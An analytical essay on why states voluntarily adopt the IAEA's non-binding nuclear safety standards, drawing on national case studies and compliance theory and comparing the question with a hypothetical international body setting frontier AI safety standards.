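# Why states voluntarily adopt non-binding international safety standards

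## What it means for a state to adopt a non-binding safety standard

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, publishes safety standards for the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and radiation, from power reactors to hospital equipment and the shipping of radioactive material. These standards are non-binding, meaning they create no legal duty for a state unless the state itself or a contract makes them binding. The agency cannot order a government that ignores them to comply. Many states, including Pakistan, the United Arab Emirates, the Netherlands and Australia, have nevertheless based national rules on them. Adoption, or uptake, means this use of an international standard in a state's own laws, regulations, licences or regulatory practice.

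States may even take up voluntary texts more readily than treaties, as Tonhauser (2009), then head of the IAEA's nuclear and treaty law section, argued in *IAEA Technical Standards Setting*. By then, 94 states had made a political commitment to a code of conduct on radioactive sources that the IAEA's General Conference adopted in 2003. Over the same years, only ten states consented to be bound by the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The comparison is limited because the convention dates from 1994, so the count leaves out every state that joined in its first nine years, and because the convention covers nuclear power plants, which most countries do not have. A political commitment is also easier to make than a treaty obligation, though all 94 states were free not to make one.

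### Who writes the standards, and what "not binding" means

The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, authorises it to establish safety standards. Drafting takes several years. IAEA staff and outside experts write a text, specialist committees review it, and member states then have 120 days to comment before a Commission on Safety Standards endorses the final draft. The agency describes the outcome as an international consensus. But according to its staff's training slides (IAEA 2017), a country's silence during drafting counts as having no objection, so a state can be part of the consensus without having read the standard.

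The standards come in three tiers:

- The Safety Fundamentals are a single short publication with one overall safety objective and ten principles, on matters such as who bears responsibility for safety and how to limit risks to individuals.
- The Safety Requirements, which the IAEA divides into seven general and seven specific publications, contain the conditions that facilities, operators and regulators have to meet. They use the word "shall".
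- The Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting the requirements and use the word "should". An operator can take another route if it leads to the same result.

The Board of Governors, on which member states sit, approves the Fundamentals and the Requirements. The Director General, the agency's chief official, approves the Guides. The IAEA training course *Overview of the IAEA Safety Standards* (Nikolaki, 2025) lists 133 published standards. The great majority are Guides.

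The IAEA's safety standards use the word "shall" even though they are not binding on states. Regulations use the same word, so a government that likes a requirement can copy the sentence into national law almost unchanged. In its long-term plan for the standards, the IAEA (2025) gave this practice as a reason for keeping the texts stable, especially the upper two tiers.

The standards can become binding in two ways without a national regulator deciding to adopt them. First, they bind the IAEA in its own work and states in any operation the IAEA assists, so a government that wants the agency's help with a project must accept them. Second, other international agreements incorporate them. As Tonhauser noted, the rules of the international civil aviation and maritime organisations and European agreements on road and rail freight draw on the IAEA's transport regulations. A company that flies radioactive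 material abroad is therefore already following IAEA text through aviation rules. Some of what looks like voluntary adoption is a state bringing its domestic rules into line with these obligations.

### Five forms of adoption

The simplest way to adopt a standard is to copy it. Australia's 2014 code for moving radioactive material by road, rail and inland waterway, published in the *Radiation Protection Series* of the federal radiation safety agency, ARPANSA, reproduces the IAEA's 2012 transport regulations in full. The copied text fills nearly all of the code's 170-odd pages. It follows nine short clauses that fit it to Australia, for instance by listing the authorities in each state and territory. The code became law only where an Australian state or territory legislated for it. Western Australia has done so for the next edition. According to the Radiological Council's *Transport Regulations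 Amended* (2022), the state's regulations now define "International Regulations" as the IAEA's 2018 text, as set out and modified in the national code.

A state that adapts a standard keeps the IAEA's text but amends it. The Dutch government did this in a ministerial rule on quality assurance at nuclear power plants, published in the Staatscourant, its official gazette, as *Regeling kwaliteitsborging kerncentrales* (2004). The rule required plants to comply with an IAEA code and twelve of its guides, subject to amendments listed in an annex. The annex changed "should" to "shall" in fourteen sections of the guide on plant operation. The ministries mostly kept "should" elsewhere, partly because they had added a sentence to the code requiring licensees to follow the guides or justify an alternative that is at least as safe. One amendment, on controlling changes to a plant's organisation, drew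 on the experience of British inspectors.

A state that cites a standard by reference points to the text instead of copying it. The Netherlands moved to this form in 2025, and its nuclear regulator, ANVS, explained why in *Toelichtend Verslag Herziening Handreiking VOBK 2025* (2025), a report on the revision of its guideline for the design and operation of nuclear installations. The old guideline ran to 134 pages. Staff checked its rules line by line and found that most were translations of German requirements and a large number were word-for-word IAEA text. The replacement drops the duplicates. In the consultation draft, *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), one sentence tells applicants to evaluate a site according to the relevant IAEA requirements, and another refers them to the IAEA requirements for designing and operating power plants. The draft adds national requirements only where ANVS wanted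 something more specific or stricter.

That Dutch guideline, like the international document it cites, has no legal force. In a policy rule of March 2026, however, the regulator, ANVS (2026), committed itself to applying the guideline whenever it assesses a licence application for a new installation, though an applicant may depart from it by demonstrating equivalent safety. The responsible ministry has announced a change in the law that would let the regulator turn the same material into binding regulation, without any need to change the IAEA's wording.

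Some states use the standards to fill gaps in their own unfinished regulations. When Turkey contracted for its first nuclear power plant, at Akkuyu, its regulations were incomplete. According to the IAEA's *Experiences of Member States in Building a Regulatory Framework for the Oversight*, a collection of country case studies, the Turkish regulator issued a directive in 2011 that created a list of applicable rules for each project. The list included Turkish legislation, IAEA requirements, the requirements of the vendor country (the state whose industry supplies the reactor) and, where necessary, those of a third party. Once approved, it became the plant's licensing basis, the set of rules and standards against which the regulator judges the plant.

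The lightest form of adoption is to use the standards as a benchmark. The United Kingdom wrote its own Safety Assessment Principles, the criteria by which its inspectors judge a nuclear operator's safety case, rather than copying the IAEA standards or simply citing them. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*, a page by the British regulator, ONR, describes how ONR compared the principles with the IAEA standards when it last reviewed them, and how it was doing the same with its more detailed technical guides. This kind of adoption is hard to see from outside, because a reader who searched the British principles for IAEA wording might find little and wrongly conclude that the standards had no influence.

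A state that copies, adapts or cites an international standard decides which edition applies. The Dutch rule of 2004 names the IAEA's 1996 edition, and the Western Australian regulations name the 2018 edition. When the IAEA revises a standard, the old edition continues to apply in these jurisdictions until they decide to change it. Governments therefore face a new decision with each revision, and some take longer than others. The IAEA recommended that states adopt its revised transport regulations within five years. ARPANSA's *Code for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2019) carries a notice that the 2014 or even the 2008 edition remains current in some Australian jurisdictions, pending changes to their laws.

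### Paper, practice and effect

All five forms concern texts and how regulators use them, not whether anyone is safer as a result. It therefore helps to distinguish between adoption on paper, application by the regulator, and effect on safety.

Adoption on paper is the easiest to observe because laws and regulations are public. Application means that the regulator uses the standard when it grants a licence, inspects a site or orders a repair. In April 2026, for example, the Dutch regulator acted on its own initiative to replace the licence conditions for the Borssele nuclear plant with an updated set that includes more recent IAEA standards (ANVS, 2026). Inspectors can check whether the operator meets these conditions, and an operator that fails to meet them is in breach of its licence.

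A count of states with IAEA standards in their licensing rules would have included Türkiye long before it had the staff and regulations to apply them fully. Its regulator licensed construction of the first Akkuyu reactor in April 2018, using the list of rules described above. In September 2022, sixteen regulators from fifteen countries visited to review the country's new regulatory authority. They reported in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Türkiye* (2022) that the authority had started to write regulations in line with IAEA standards, but that completing them was still one of its main challenges, more than four years into construction. They also called for further work on its technical capability to oversee the building site. These gaps do not imply bad faith, since the government had asked for the review and was paying for 132 students to train abroad for the regulator.

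In mock compliance, a state adopts a standard on paper but its practice doesn't change. Practice can also stay the same because it already met the standard. When Australia moved to the IAEA's 2012 transport regulations, for example, ARPANSA described the main changes as "machinery, grammatical or clarifying in nature" and expected little or no cost to industry. Legislation can look the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence of what operators and inspectors were doing before the state adopted the standard.

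A standard's effect on safety is the hardest of the three to establish. Severe reactor accidents are too rare for a useful comparison between states that adopted a standard and states that did not, and the two groups also differ in wealth, reactor design and experience. Peer reviews do not provide a substitute measure. The IAEA report on Türkiye opens with a warning that the number of recommendations in it does not measure a country's safety and should not be compared between countries.

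Adopting more of a standard does not necessarily make a state's rules stricter. The Dutch regulator, ANVS, says its old guideline already met the IAEA standards and was stricter in places. The 2025 revision relies much more on IAEA text, but ANVS listed only three substantive changes. One added a seven-day target to the existing three-day minimum for how long a plant must cope without outside help. A measure of adoption would show a large increase for the Netherlands in 2025, although most of the change was editorial. Evidence that states adopt a standard, even if many do, therefore only partly explains why they adopt it and shows very little about whether the standard protects anyone.

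### The five drivers and the AI case

A driver is a reason for a state to adopt a standard it is free to ignore. Five recur in explanations of uptake. The first is borrowed expertise, which saves a regulator work because specialists elsewhere have already developed the rules. The second is legitimacy, since a government's neighbours, trading partners and own public may trust an internationally agreed text more than one written at home. The third is legal defence, where a standard is used to show, in court or in a trade dispute, that a state or company took reasonable care or that a rule has a sound basis. The fourth is commercial pressure. Vendors, lenders and insurers can make compliance a condition of a sale, a loan or a policy, which makes adoption less voluntary in practice even though the law does not require it. The fifth is peer review, in which foreign colleagues assess a regulator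 against the standard.

The AI case is a hypothetical international agency, with states as its members, that issues written safety standards for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The agency cannot impose its standards, license a model or punish a government. States may copy, adapt, cite or ignore what it publishes, as they may with the IAEA's texts. As of December 2026, existing bodies match this description only partly, and none combines government approval with detailed safety requirements for frontier models. Governments in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development agreed on non-binding AI principles in 2019, but these resemble the IAEA's Safety Fundamentals without the requirements and guides beneath them. The International Organization for Standardization publishes more detailed voluntary standards on AI, but its members are national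 standards bodies, many of them private, and it writes mainly for companies and other organisations. The network of government AI safety institutes formed in 2024 has the technical staff but has concentrated on methods for testing models. The case leaves open whether the agency would also review national regulators or assist states with projects, as the IAEA does, and some of the drivers depend heavily on the answer.

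## How one reason for adoption can be told from another

Türkiye could have had several motives for its 2011 directive, which included IAEA requirements in the rules for the Akkuyu plant. The regulator needed expertise, the country was buying reactors from a foreign supplier, and officials may already have expected foreign colleagues to review their work. The directive would read the same whichever motive mattered most to the people who wrote it.

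Asking officials why they adopted a standard would help only so much. They prefer to explain a rule by its merits, and they sometimes welcome outside pressure. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on how liberal policies spread between countries, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) cite the political scientist James Vreeland, who argued that governments often take loans from the International Monetary Fund because they want an outsider to impose the conditions. A researcher who found such a condition in a loan agreement might wrongly attribute the reform to outside pressure.

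### Changes that would have happened anyway

A state's motive for adopting a standard matters little if the standard changed nothing. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, calls an international rule effective if the state would have behaved differently without it. Compliance means only that a state's conduct matches the rule, and states that help write a rule can fit it to what they already do. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, measured cuts in emissions against 1990 levels. The Soviet economy collapsed soon after 1990, so Russia's emissions had already fallen steeply by the time it ratified. In negotiations over acid rain, the United States argued for a standard based on the best available technology, much of which it had already installed.

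Experienced regulators have a similar opportunity when IAEA standards are drafted. If the text matches what they already do, they have little to change when they adopt it. The Dutch revision of 2025 was largely editorial, as one would expect in that case.

Scholars debated the same problem about treaties in the 1990s. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that nobody could measure how well states keep their agreements overall. For example, they saw no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They proposed assuming that states tend to comply, because following a settled rule saves governments effort, governments have usually shaped the treaty to suit their interests, and officials feel obliged to obey the law. When a state falls short, the text may be ambiguous, the state may lack the staff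 and money to comply, or the change may take time. On this "managerial" view, clarification and technical help do more for compliance than punishment.

Part of this also applies to non-binding standards. States feel no legal obligation to follow such a standard, at least until they write it into their own law. Continuing to follow it still saves effort, because a regulator that has built its rules on IAEA text would need staff time to reconsider that choice. Limited capacity also remains a problem, as Türkiye's experience at Akkuyu showed.

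Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that a high rate of compliance may show only that states choose easy commitments. In their example, a school board member wants to know whether a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that rehearse less may have switched to easier music.

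Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They modelled two countries whose tariffs would be 100 per cent without a treaty. Each country gains by cheating until the other retaliates. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5 per cent, two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. Downs and colleagues cited the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as a real example of a shallow treaty, since most of the reduction in emissions came before states ratified it.

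Their case for enforcement depends on states gaining by cheating while others comply, and they conceded that it fails if few regulatory problems have that structure. Tariffs do, but reactor safety does only in part, because a country that skimps on safety bears much of the risk itself, though its neighbours are exposed too. The warning about selection applies either way, so a long list of adopters does not show that all of them changed course.

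Low compliance can mislead in the opposite direction. Meyer noted that some governments join an agreement knowing they will fall short, because membership brings foreign assistance or puts pressure on their successors. Non-binding texts may make this easier. In *Soft Law*, Shelton (2008) saw some evidence that states comply less with non-binding norms than with treaties but agree to more ambitious norms when they are non-binding, so the overall effect may be larger. By this reasoning, Türkiye, despite its unfinished regulations, may have changed far more than the Netherlands.

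### How policies spread

Political scientists call it diffusion when one government's choice depends systematically on the earlier choices of others. Researchers first have to rule out that each government decided alone. Two countries might adopt the same IAEA guide in the same year only because both had just ordered reactors.

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms and propose a test for each:

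- In coercion, a powerful state, or an organisation it influences, changes the costs and benefits facing a weaker one. A researcher has to name the powerful party, show that it wanted the policy, and trace the channel. Adopters should be the countries that depend on it most.
- In competition, a government follows its rivals for investment or export markets. The policy should spread among countries that sell similar things to the same buyers, and not necessarily from large economies to small ones.
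- In learning, other countries' results change a government's beliefs about what works. Visible success should come before adoption elsewhere.
- In emulation, a government does what its peers or respected experts consider proper, without being able to tell whether it works. Shared language, religion or professional ties should predict adoption even after the researcher has allowed for the other mechanisms.

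Elkins, Guzman and Simmons tested several explanations for why countries sign bilateral investment treaties, under which they promise legal protection to each other's investors. Developing countries were much more likely to sign when their closest competitors had signed. Countries that drew on IMF money were also more likely to sign, which may reflect pressure. Signings rose in years when the treaties were most strongly associated with foreign investment, as would be expected if countries were learning from others' results. Region, common language and colonial history made no detectable difference. The researchers judged competition the strongest force, though the same data also showed signs of pressure and learning.

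In some cases, the reasons for adoption cannot be separated. Lee and Strang, also in the symposium, studied cuts to public-sector employment in rich countries. Governments responded to evidence that cuts had helped other economies and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth. They were learning, but only from evidence that fit the prevailing economic doctrine.

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described similar pressures on organisations in 1983. One of their cases, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, was WNET, a New York public television station that relied on government funding and had to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. They also observed that organisations grow alike as employees move between them and industries professionalise, and that they copy competitors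 when unsure what to do.

Imitation of this kind is easy to confuse with borrowed expertise, since a regulator facing an unfamiliar reactor might copy the IAEA's text for either reason. A regulator that wanted the knowledge would probably drop the parts that do not fit its facilities and ask how the rest had worked elsewhere. One that only wanted the protection of doing what other states do would have less reason to change the text.

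Reputation adds a further complication. *Reputation and International Law* (Guzman, 2006) presents a simple model in which a state's reputation is the largest sacrifice that others expect it to make to keep a promise. They expect a larger sacrifice from a state with a good name than from one with a poor name. If a promise requires less than they expect even from the state with the poor name, they learn nothing when either state keeps it. Iceland, for example, would earn no credit for honouring a treaty not to invade Lesotho. A state with a poor name improves its standing only by keeping a promise that requires a larger sacrifice than others expect of it.

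By this logic, a regulator that adopts rules it already follows should gain little standing with foreign colleagues who know its practice, though it might still impress a public that does not. Guzman wrote about promises between states, and a government that quietly copies an IAEA guide has made no such promise. Reputation in this sense matters more when a state announces a political commitment.

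The text of a standard also affects uptake. In *Commitment and Compliance*, Shelton (2000) introduced a set of studies, focused on the environment, that compared how well states comply with non-binding principles and with law. The project's leaders expected compliance to vary with the institutional setting, regional diversity, the type of obligation, and the norm's specificity. A vague principle is easy to accept and hard to violate, so a researcher who compares uptake of the IAEA's ten principles with uptake of a detailed guide on plant operation is comparing responses to very different demands.

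### What each driver predicts

The five drivers do not correspond one-to-one with these theories. Borrowed expertise works mainly through learning, legitimacy works through both emulation and reputation, and commercial pressure can work through coercion by a lender or competition for investment. Legal defence and peer review each involve several mechanisms. The predictions below are deductions from the theories, not findings.

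| Driver | Who adopts | When | Which parts | How deeply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed expertise | Regulators with few specialists, or any regulator facing a technology new to it | Before the first licence; less once it has its own experts | Detailed technical guidance, often whole texts | Into daily use, as far as staff can apply it |
| Legitimacy | States with close regional, cultural or professional ties to earlier adopters | After peers adopt, or after public trust falls | Principles and other parts that outsiders notice | Often on paper only |
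| Legal defence | States whose rules or companies are likely to face a court or trade panel | Before a foreseeable dispute, or after a ruling that relies on the standard | Precise provisions on the disputed conduct | As far as a judge would check |
| Commercial pressure | Buyers and borrowers with few alternatives; countries whose rivals have adopted | Before a contract, loan or insurance policy takes effect | Whatever the contract names | As far as the other party verifies, perhaps only until the final payment |
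| Peer review | States that invite reviewers or expect them back | Before a visit and its follow-up | Whatever reviewers examine, mainly the regulator's powers and organisation | Into practice if reviewers observe inspections; otherwise on paper |

The timing of adoption and the choice of text are probably the best ways to tell one reason from another. Many reasons would lead a country to adopt IAEA standards around the time of its first reactor, so adoption at that point does little to distinguish them. The regulator's behavior ten years later is more informative. If it wanted expertise, it has reason to adopt a new edition that contains new technical knowledge, and to depart from the text where its own specialists now know better. If it was satisfying a lender, it has little reason to change the rules once the loan is repaid.

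### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a state adopts a standard when the total benefit from the five drivers exceeds the cost of adoption. The numbers below are invented and the units arbitrary. For a newcomer about to license its first plant, adoption costs 11 because it must hire inspectors and write most of its rules from scratch. For an established regulator with decades of experience, adoption costs 6, mostly for revising rules that already work.

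| Driver | Newcomer's benefit | Newcomer's total without this driver (cost 11) | Established regulator's benefit | Established regulator's total without this driver (cost 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed expertise | 6 | 10: collapses | 1 | 8: survives |
| Legitimacy | 2 | 14: survives | 4 | 5: collapses |
| Legal defence | 1 | 15: survives | 2 | 7: survives |
| Commercial pressure | 6 | 10: collapses | 1 | 8: survives |
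| Peer review | 1 | 15: survives | 1 | 8: survives |
| All five together | 16 | | 9 | |

Both states adopt, so a count of adopters would treat them alike. The newcomer's benefits exceed its cost by 5, so it would not adopt if it lost any driver worth 5 or more. Expertise and commercial pressure are each that large, so one scholar could correctly show that expertise was indispensable and another could show the same of commercial pressure. The newcomer would still adopt if it lost all three small drivers, because its benefits would be 12 and its cost 11. For the established regulator, only legitimacy is indispensable.

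By 2009 the IAEA had helped more than 100 member states draft national legislation, according to Tonhauser. If such help reduced a newcomer's burden of adoption from 11 to 9, the newcomer would still adopt the standards after losing any single driver, because the remaining drivers would total at least 10. A researcher who studied the loss of each driver separately would find no effect and might conclude that none of them mattered. Yet if expertise and commercial pressure both disappeared, the total would fall to 4 and the newcomer would no longer adopt the standards.

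Adding up the drivers also assumes they are independent, which they often won't be. Suppose 2 of the newcomer's 6 points of expertise come from the reactor vendor's training. If the sale falls through, the newcomer loses 8 points instead of 6, and its total drops to 8, below even the reduced cost of 9.

### Adoption on paper only

The example so far leaves out mock compliance, a term that the political economist Andrew Walter used in a 2008 book on East Asian governments and international financial standards. The newcomer with a cost of 11 gains 5 on balance from full adoption. Suppose that adoption on paper costs only 3. It brings no expertise or legal defence, because both require the regulator to use the standard. But if outsiders cannot observe practice, it still brings all the benefits of legitimacy, commercial pressure and peer review, which total 9. The newcomer then gains 6 on balance,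 1 more than from full adoption.

Checks by outsiders can reverse this. If the lender sends engineers to the site and adoption on paper then earns only half the commercial benefit, its net gain falls to 3 and full adoption is the better choice. Reasons for adoption that depend on what outsiders believe therefore lead to full adoption only when outsiders can check what the state does in practice.

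States can adopt a standard without fully carrying it out even when they don't intend to deceive anyone. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons, 2010), a later review of the field, describes how social pressure to match peers can produce superficial compliance without any change in values. A study by Strang and Chang, which Simmons and colleagues report, found that many countries ratified international labour treaties on welfare rights, but that ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The poorer countries lacked the resources to follow through, and they may have signed in good faith.

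### Ninety-four states against ten

Tonhauser's comparison of the code on radioactive sources with the Convention on Nuclear Safety illustrates these difficulties with real counts. The two texts differ in age and in the facilities they cover, and the difference in age also affects which states were counted. The 94 states counted for the code include those keenest on it, while the ten counted for the convention were latecomers.

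In the same passage, Tonhauser also gave a figure of 47 states for the 1979 convention on the physical protection of nuclear material. Both conventions are binding, so their legal status cannot explain why the 1979 convention drew nearly five times as many states as the other.

Domestic politics helps to explain why governments find a political commitment easier to make than a treaty. Simmons notes that ratifying a treaty requires a legislative majority in most countries, and Shelton observes that non-binding texts spare governments the domestic political fight over ratification. The code may have attracted more states because it was easier to adopt, without offering larger benefits. The difficulty of ratification can also screen out governments that are not sincere, so ten ratifications might reveal more about intentions than 94 declarations do.

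Tonhauser argued that non-binding texts had succeeded in implementation as well as adherence, but all three figures count only adherence. A fairer test would compare states with the same kinds of facilities, follow both groups for the same number of years after each text opened, and examine what changed in national law and inspections. For the code, researchers would need to find out how many of the 94 states changed how they license and track radioactive sources after adopting it, and how many were already doing what it recommends.

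## Borrowed expertise for regulators with little capacity

A government that decides to build its first nuclear power plant needs safety rules years before the plant produces electricity, because suppliers have to know what to design for and the regulator needs criteria for judging their application. But a country without reactors has had little reason to train people in reactor physics or accident analysis, so it has few specialists who could write the rules.

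An IAEA text gives such a regulator wording to copy and also covers subjects that a newcomer might not think of. One Safety Guide, on the infrastructure a country needs for a first nuclear programme, groups the steps under 20 headings and divides them into three phases, from early studies to the start of operation. In the IAEA's *Experiences of Member States in Building a Regulatory Framework*, the 2021 collection of case studies that describes Akkuyu, the Belarusian regulator listed making full use of this guide from the outset among the main lessons of its first ten years.

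IAEA requirements apply to reactors of many designs, so a government can also use them before it has chosen a reactor. Türkiye's regulator based most of its regulations on them. Türkiye issued a regulation on plant design in 2008 and one on siting in 2009, before it signed its agreement with Russia in 2010. It could not have copied the supplier's national rules then, because nobody knew who the supplier would be.

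### What 26 governments reported in 1990

In 1988 the IAEA revised its codes on the safety of nuclear power plants, the forerunners of today's Safety Requirements. Hans Blix, then the Director General, sent the revised codes to member states and asked whether national rules were consistent with them. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Matters Relating to Nuclear Safety* (1990) summarises the replies. By the end of June 1990, 26 governments had answered, and 22 of them had nuclear power programmes or planned to start one. Most were using the codes to write or revise national rules, or intended to. States still building a regulatory system used them extensively, more than states with well-developed systems did. Two governments had adopted several codes almost whole, with small changes to fit other national laws or to make a general requirement more specific.

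This is what one would expect if states adopt standards for the knowledge in them, but the evidence is thin. The IAEA asked governments about its own codes, and replying was voluntary. An earlier questionnaire drew usable answers from 30 states that ran or planned nuclear power programmes (IAEA 1988), so at least eight such states probably never replied about the codes. Governments that had not used the codes had less reason to reply. The 1990 summary also gives no measure of "extensive" use, and it combines states that were using the codes with states that only intended to.

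Established regulators may have used the codes less for more than one reason. Most already considered their rules generally consistent with the codes, and government experts had revised the codes. One state that had not finished comparing its rules with the codes had actively helped write the new versions. In such cases, the knowledge may have gone from the regulator to the IAEA. The agency's staff also warned that the codes and national rules were difficult to compare directly, because both left room for interpretation and countries kept their more specific requirements in lower-level guidelines.

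### Where five countries found their rules

The 2021 case studies show more clearly what states took from the IAEA and what they had to find elsewhere. The United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Belarus and Bangladesh were embarking countries, which were building or planning their first nuclear power plant. Pakistan had run one since 1971 and was adding more. All five bought from an established supplier (Russia, China or South Korea) whose home regulator had already licensed a similar plant.

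| Country | Use of international texts | Main source of technical detail | Size of the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Starting point for many regulations | Korean standards and US regulatory guides | About 110 staff in 2010, 220 in 2019 |
| Türkiye | Basis of most existing regulations, and part of the licensing basis for Akkuyu | Russian regulations, standards and guides | About 73 technical staff in the nuclear safety department in 2016 |
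| Belarus | Russian rules could fill gaps only if they followed international standards | National technical norms and Russian regulations | 39 posts at first, 82 from 2013 |
| Bangladesh | Default wherever national rules named no standard | Russian regulations, codes and standards | 30 technical staff in 2019 |
| Pakistan | Basis of most later regulations | Vendor-country rules at first | About 850 staff in 2017 |

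Experts from the national regulators supplied this information, and the IAEA did not edit it or check it against the standards. The collection also includes no country that ignored the IAEA, so it cannot show how a newcomer would have managed without the IAEA.

In all five countries, regulators took high-level requirements from national or IAEA texts and turned to the vendor country for detail. They needed that detail because an international requirement has to suit every modern reactor. It can oblige a designer to plan for earthquakes but cannot give the dimensions of a particular pipe support. In Bangladesh, rules from 1997 already required the regulator to follow IAEA standards by default and, where it judged them inadequate, to adopt those of another national or international body. The regulator later used this provision to bring in the Russian documents.

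Pakistan came closest to starting without the IAEA. It based its first regulations on vendor-country requirements and most of the later ones on IAEA standards. A newcomer can therefore start with its supplier's rules alone, which suggests that some of the adopters in 1990 would have had rules of some kind even without the IAEA. Pakistan's regulator relied more on international texts as it grew, which fits poorly with the idea that regulators need them less as they gain experience. One plausible reason is that Canada had supplied the country's first reactor and China the later ones, so no single vendor's rules suited them all. Another possible reason is that Pakistan wanted international acceptance.

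### What it took to license a plant in the UAE

The UAE had regulated only radiation sources, such as hospital and industrial equipment, before it published its nuclear policy in 2008. A law of September 2009 created the new regulator and required it to take account of international recommendations, including the IAEA standards. By the time it received the first application for a construction licence in December 2010, the regulator had issued seven regulations for the nuclear programme, on subjects including siting, design, radiation doses, physical protection and the contents of the application.

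The UAE's nuclear regulator hired about 110 people, including experienced foreigners in senior posts. Ian Grant, its former deputy director general of operations, described its review of a 9,000-page licence application in World Nuclear News' *UAE regulatory experience provides lessons for SMR deployment* (2020). The review took the equivalent of about 30 full-time staff, plus a similar number from technical support organisations, which are specialist bodies that carry out safety analysis for regulators. The reviewers had no fire protection engineer, for example, so they hired one through a contractor. They divided their evaluation into 223 sections, and the regulator issued the licence in July 2012, about nineteen months after the application.

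Korean regulators gave the UAE's reviewers translated safety evaluations of the Shin Kori units and held workshops to explain their findings. These units were the project's reference plant, a similar plant in the vendor country that a regulator uses for comparison. The UAE's reviewers drew on the Korean assessment where the two designs were the same and carried out their own where the site, design or operation differed. Reviewing later applications took far fewer people.

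The IAEA's texts were thus a fairly small part of what the UAE borrowed, and a poorer country could not have bought the rest so quickly. But the texts may have made the rest easier to borrow. Grant attributed the UAE's access to the Korean material to common regulatory standards and processes, and to good relations between the two regulators. When two regulators have to establish much the same things about a reactor, one can use the other's findings.

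### Türkiye's order of priority

The Turkish regulator's 2011 directive required each project to have a reference plant as well as a list of applicable rules. *Akkuyu NPP* (Kogay, 2016) gives the order in which the listed rules applied: Turkish regulations, IAEA safety requirements, the vendor country's regulations and, last, the nuclear standards of third countries. Kogay was a director at the project company, which a Russian consortium owned.

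In a hypothetical case, a Turkish inspector has to decide whether a flaw in a weld is small enough to accept. The inspector first looks for a limit in the Turkish regulations, which are mostly general. The IAEA requirements call for good engineering practice but give no figure for this weld either. The Russian regulations do, so the inspector uses the Russian figure. But if the Russian regulations allowed something that an IAEA requirement excluded, the IAEA requirement would take priority, even though most of the technical detail came from Russia.

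That protection was valuable because the company itself prepared the list, in negotiation with the regulator. The regulator's Atomic Energy Commission approved the list in November 2012 and a revised version two years later. A regulator with few specialists would have struggled to find weaknesses in hundreds of foreign rules, but it could insist that they meet an outside standard. Belarus similarly allowed Russian regulations to fill gaps only if they followed international standards. IAEA texts gave both countries some independence from the supplier.

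In August 2012 the commission approved Novovoronezh II, in Russia, as the reference plant. The plant did not begin operating until 2016, so at first the Turkish regulator could draw on its design documents but not on an operating record. The regulator used the comparison to give its staff experience. According to the IAEA, however, only the UAE reported using safety assessments by the vendor country's regulator to support its own licensing review.

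Foreign rules also caused problems. The Turkish regulator asked for translations of every foreign document in the licensing basis and found it hard to be sure of their quality. Its officials also warned that requirements taken from the Russian legal system could leave unexpected weaknesses when moved to another. Staff had to understand the Russian system as well as the text to apply the requirements properly.

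Lack of knowledge does not explain all of Türkiye's delays in adopting international standards. The IAEA's code on government organisation already recommended in the 1980s that a nuclear regulator should not also promote nuclear power. In an IAEA survey published in 1988, six of the 28 countries that answered a question on this had no regulator independent of the organisations promoting nuclear power. Türkiye's regulator kept some promotional duties until July 2018, three months after it had licensed construction at Akkuyu. Turkish officials knew about the requirement. They explained that changing an old law was difficult and that the change had not been urgent without a nuclear programme.

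### Rules without inspectors

A regulator that copies a requirement in days still needs years to train people to judge whether a reactor meets it. Türkiye planned to have 120 technical staff in its nuclear safety department by 2016, but had about 73 in June of that year. It hired Czech and German firms to help review the applications for the first two reactors, after national procurement law had delayed the contracts.

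The Belarusian regulator started with 39 posts in 2007. The government raised the number to 82 in 2013, the year construction of the first reactor began, after an IAEA mission had recommended strengthening the regulator. The regulator then had to recruit 45 people quickly, and 22 of them were young professionals with no regulatory experience. Its officials later concluded that selection and training should have begun while candidates were still at university. Russian regulators helped to train the staff and advised them during complex inspections of the plant.

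The gap was widest in Bangladesh. Its 2012 nuclear law drew on the IAEA's handbook on nuclear law and gave the regulator functions in line with the IAEA's requirements. The regulator licensed construction of one Russian reactor in November 2017 and a second in July 2018. In 2019 it had 30 technical staff, 35 support staff and 20 outsourced workers, and estimated it would need 360 people by the end of 2025. The first reactor was due to start up in 2023. The regulator had issued only two documents of its own by then, a site evaluation guide and a set of rules for its employees.

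A technical support organisation attached to the Russian regulator helped Bangladesh review the licensing documents, inspect the work and draft new regulations. Russia supplied the reactor, most of the detailed rules and many of the people who checked the reactor against those rules. The Russian specialists may have been rigorous, but Bangladesh had few people who could assess their work. India's regulator and the IAEA also provided support, which made Bangladesh somewhat less dependent on Russia.

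In the earlier worked example, an international text lowers the newcomer's cost of writing rules but leaves most of the cost of hiring inspectors. The saving comes early, when a new regulator is weakest, but it is easy to overestimate because a shortage of reviewers is harder to see than a set of borrowed documents.

### Governments without AI expertise

Far more governments lack specialists in frontier AI than lack nuclear engineers. The network of AI safety institutes began in 2024 with ten members, counting the European Union as one. Kenya was the only African member, and Latin America had none. Membership is only a rough guide to capacity, since China and India were not founding members, but few other governments outside the network could have tested a frontier model themselves.

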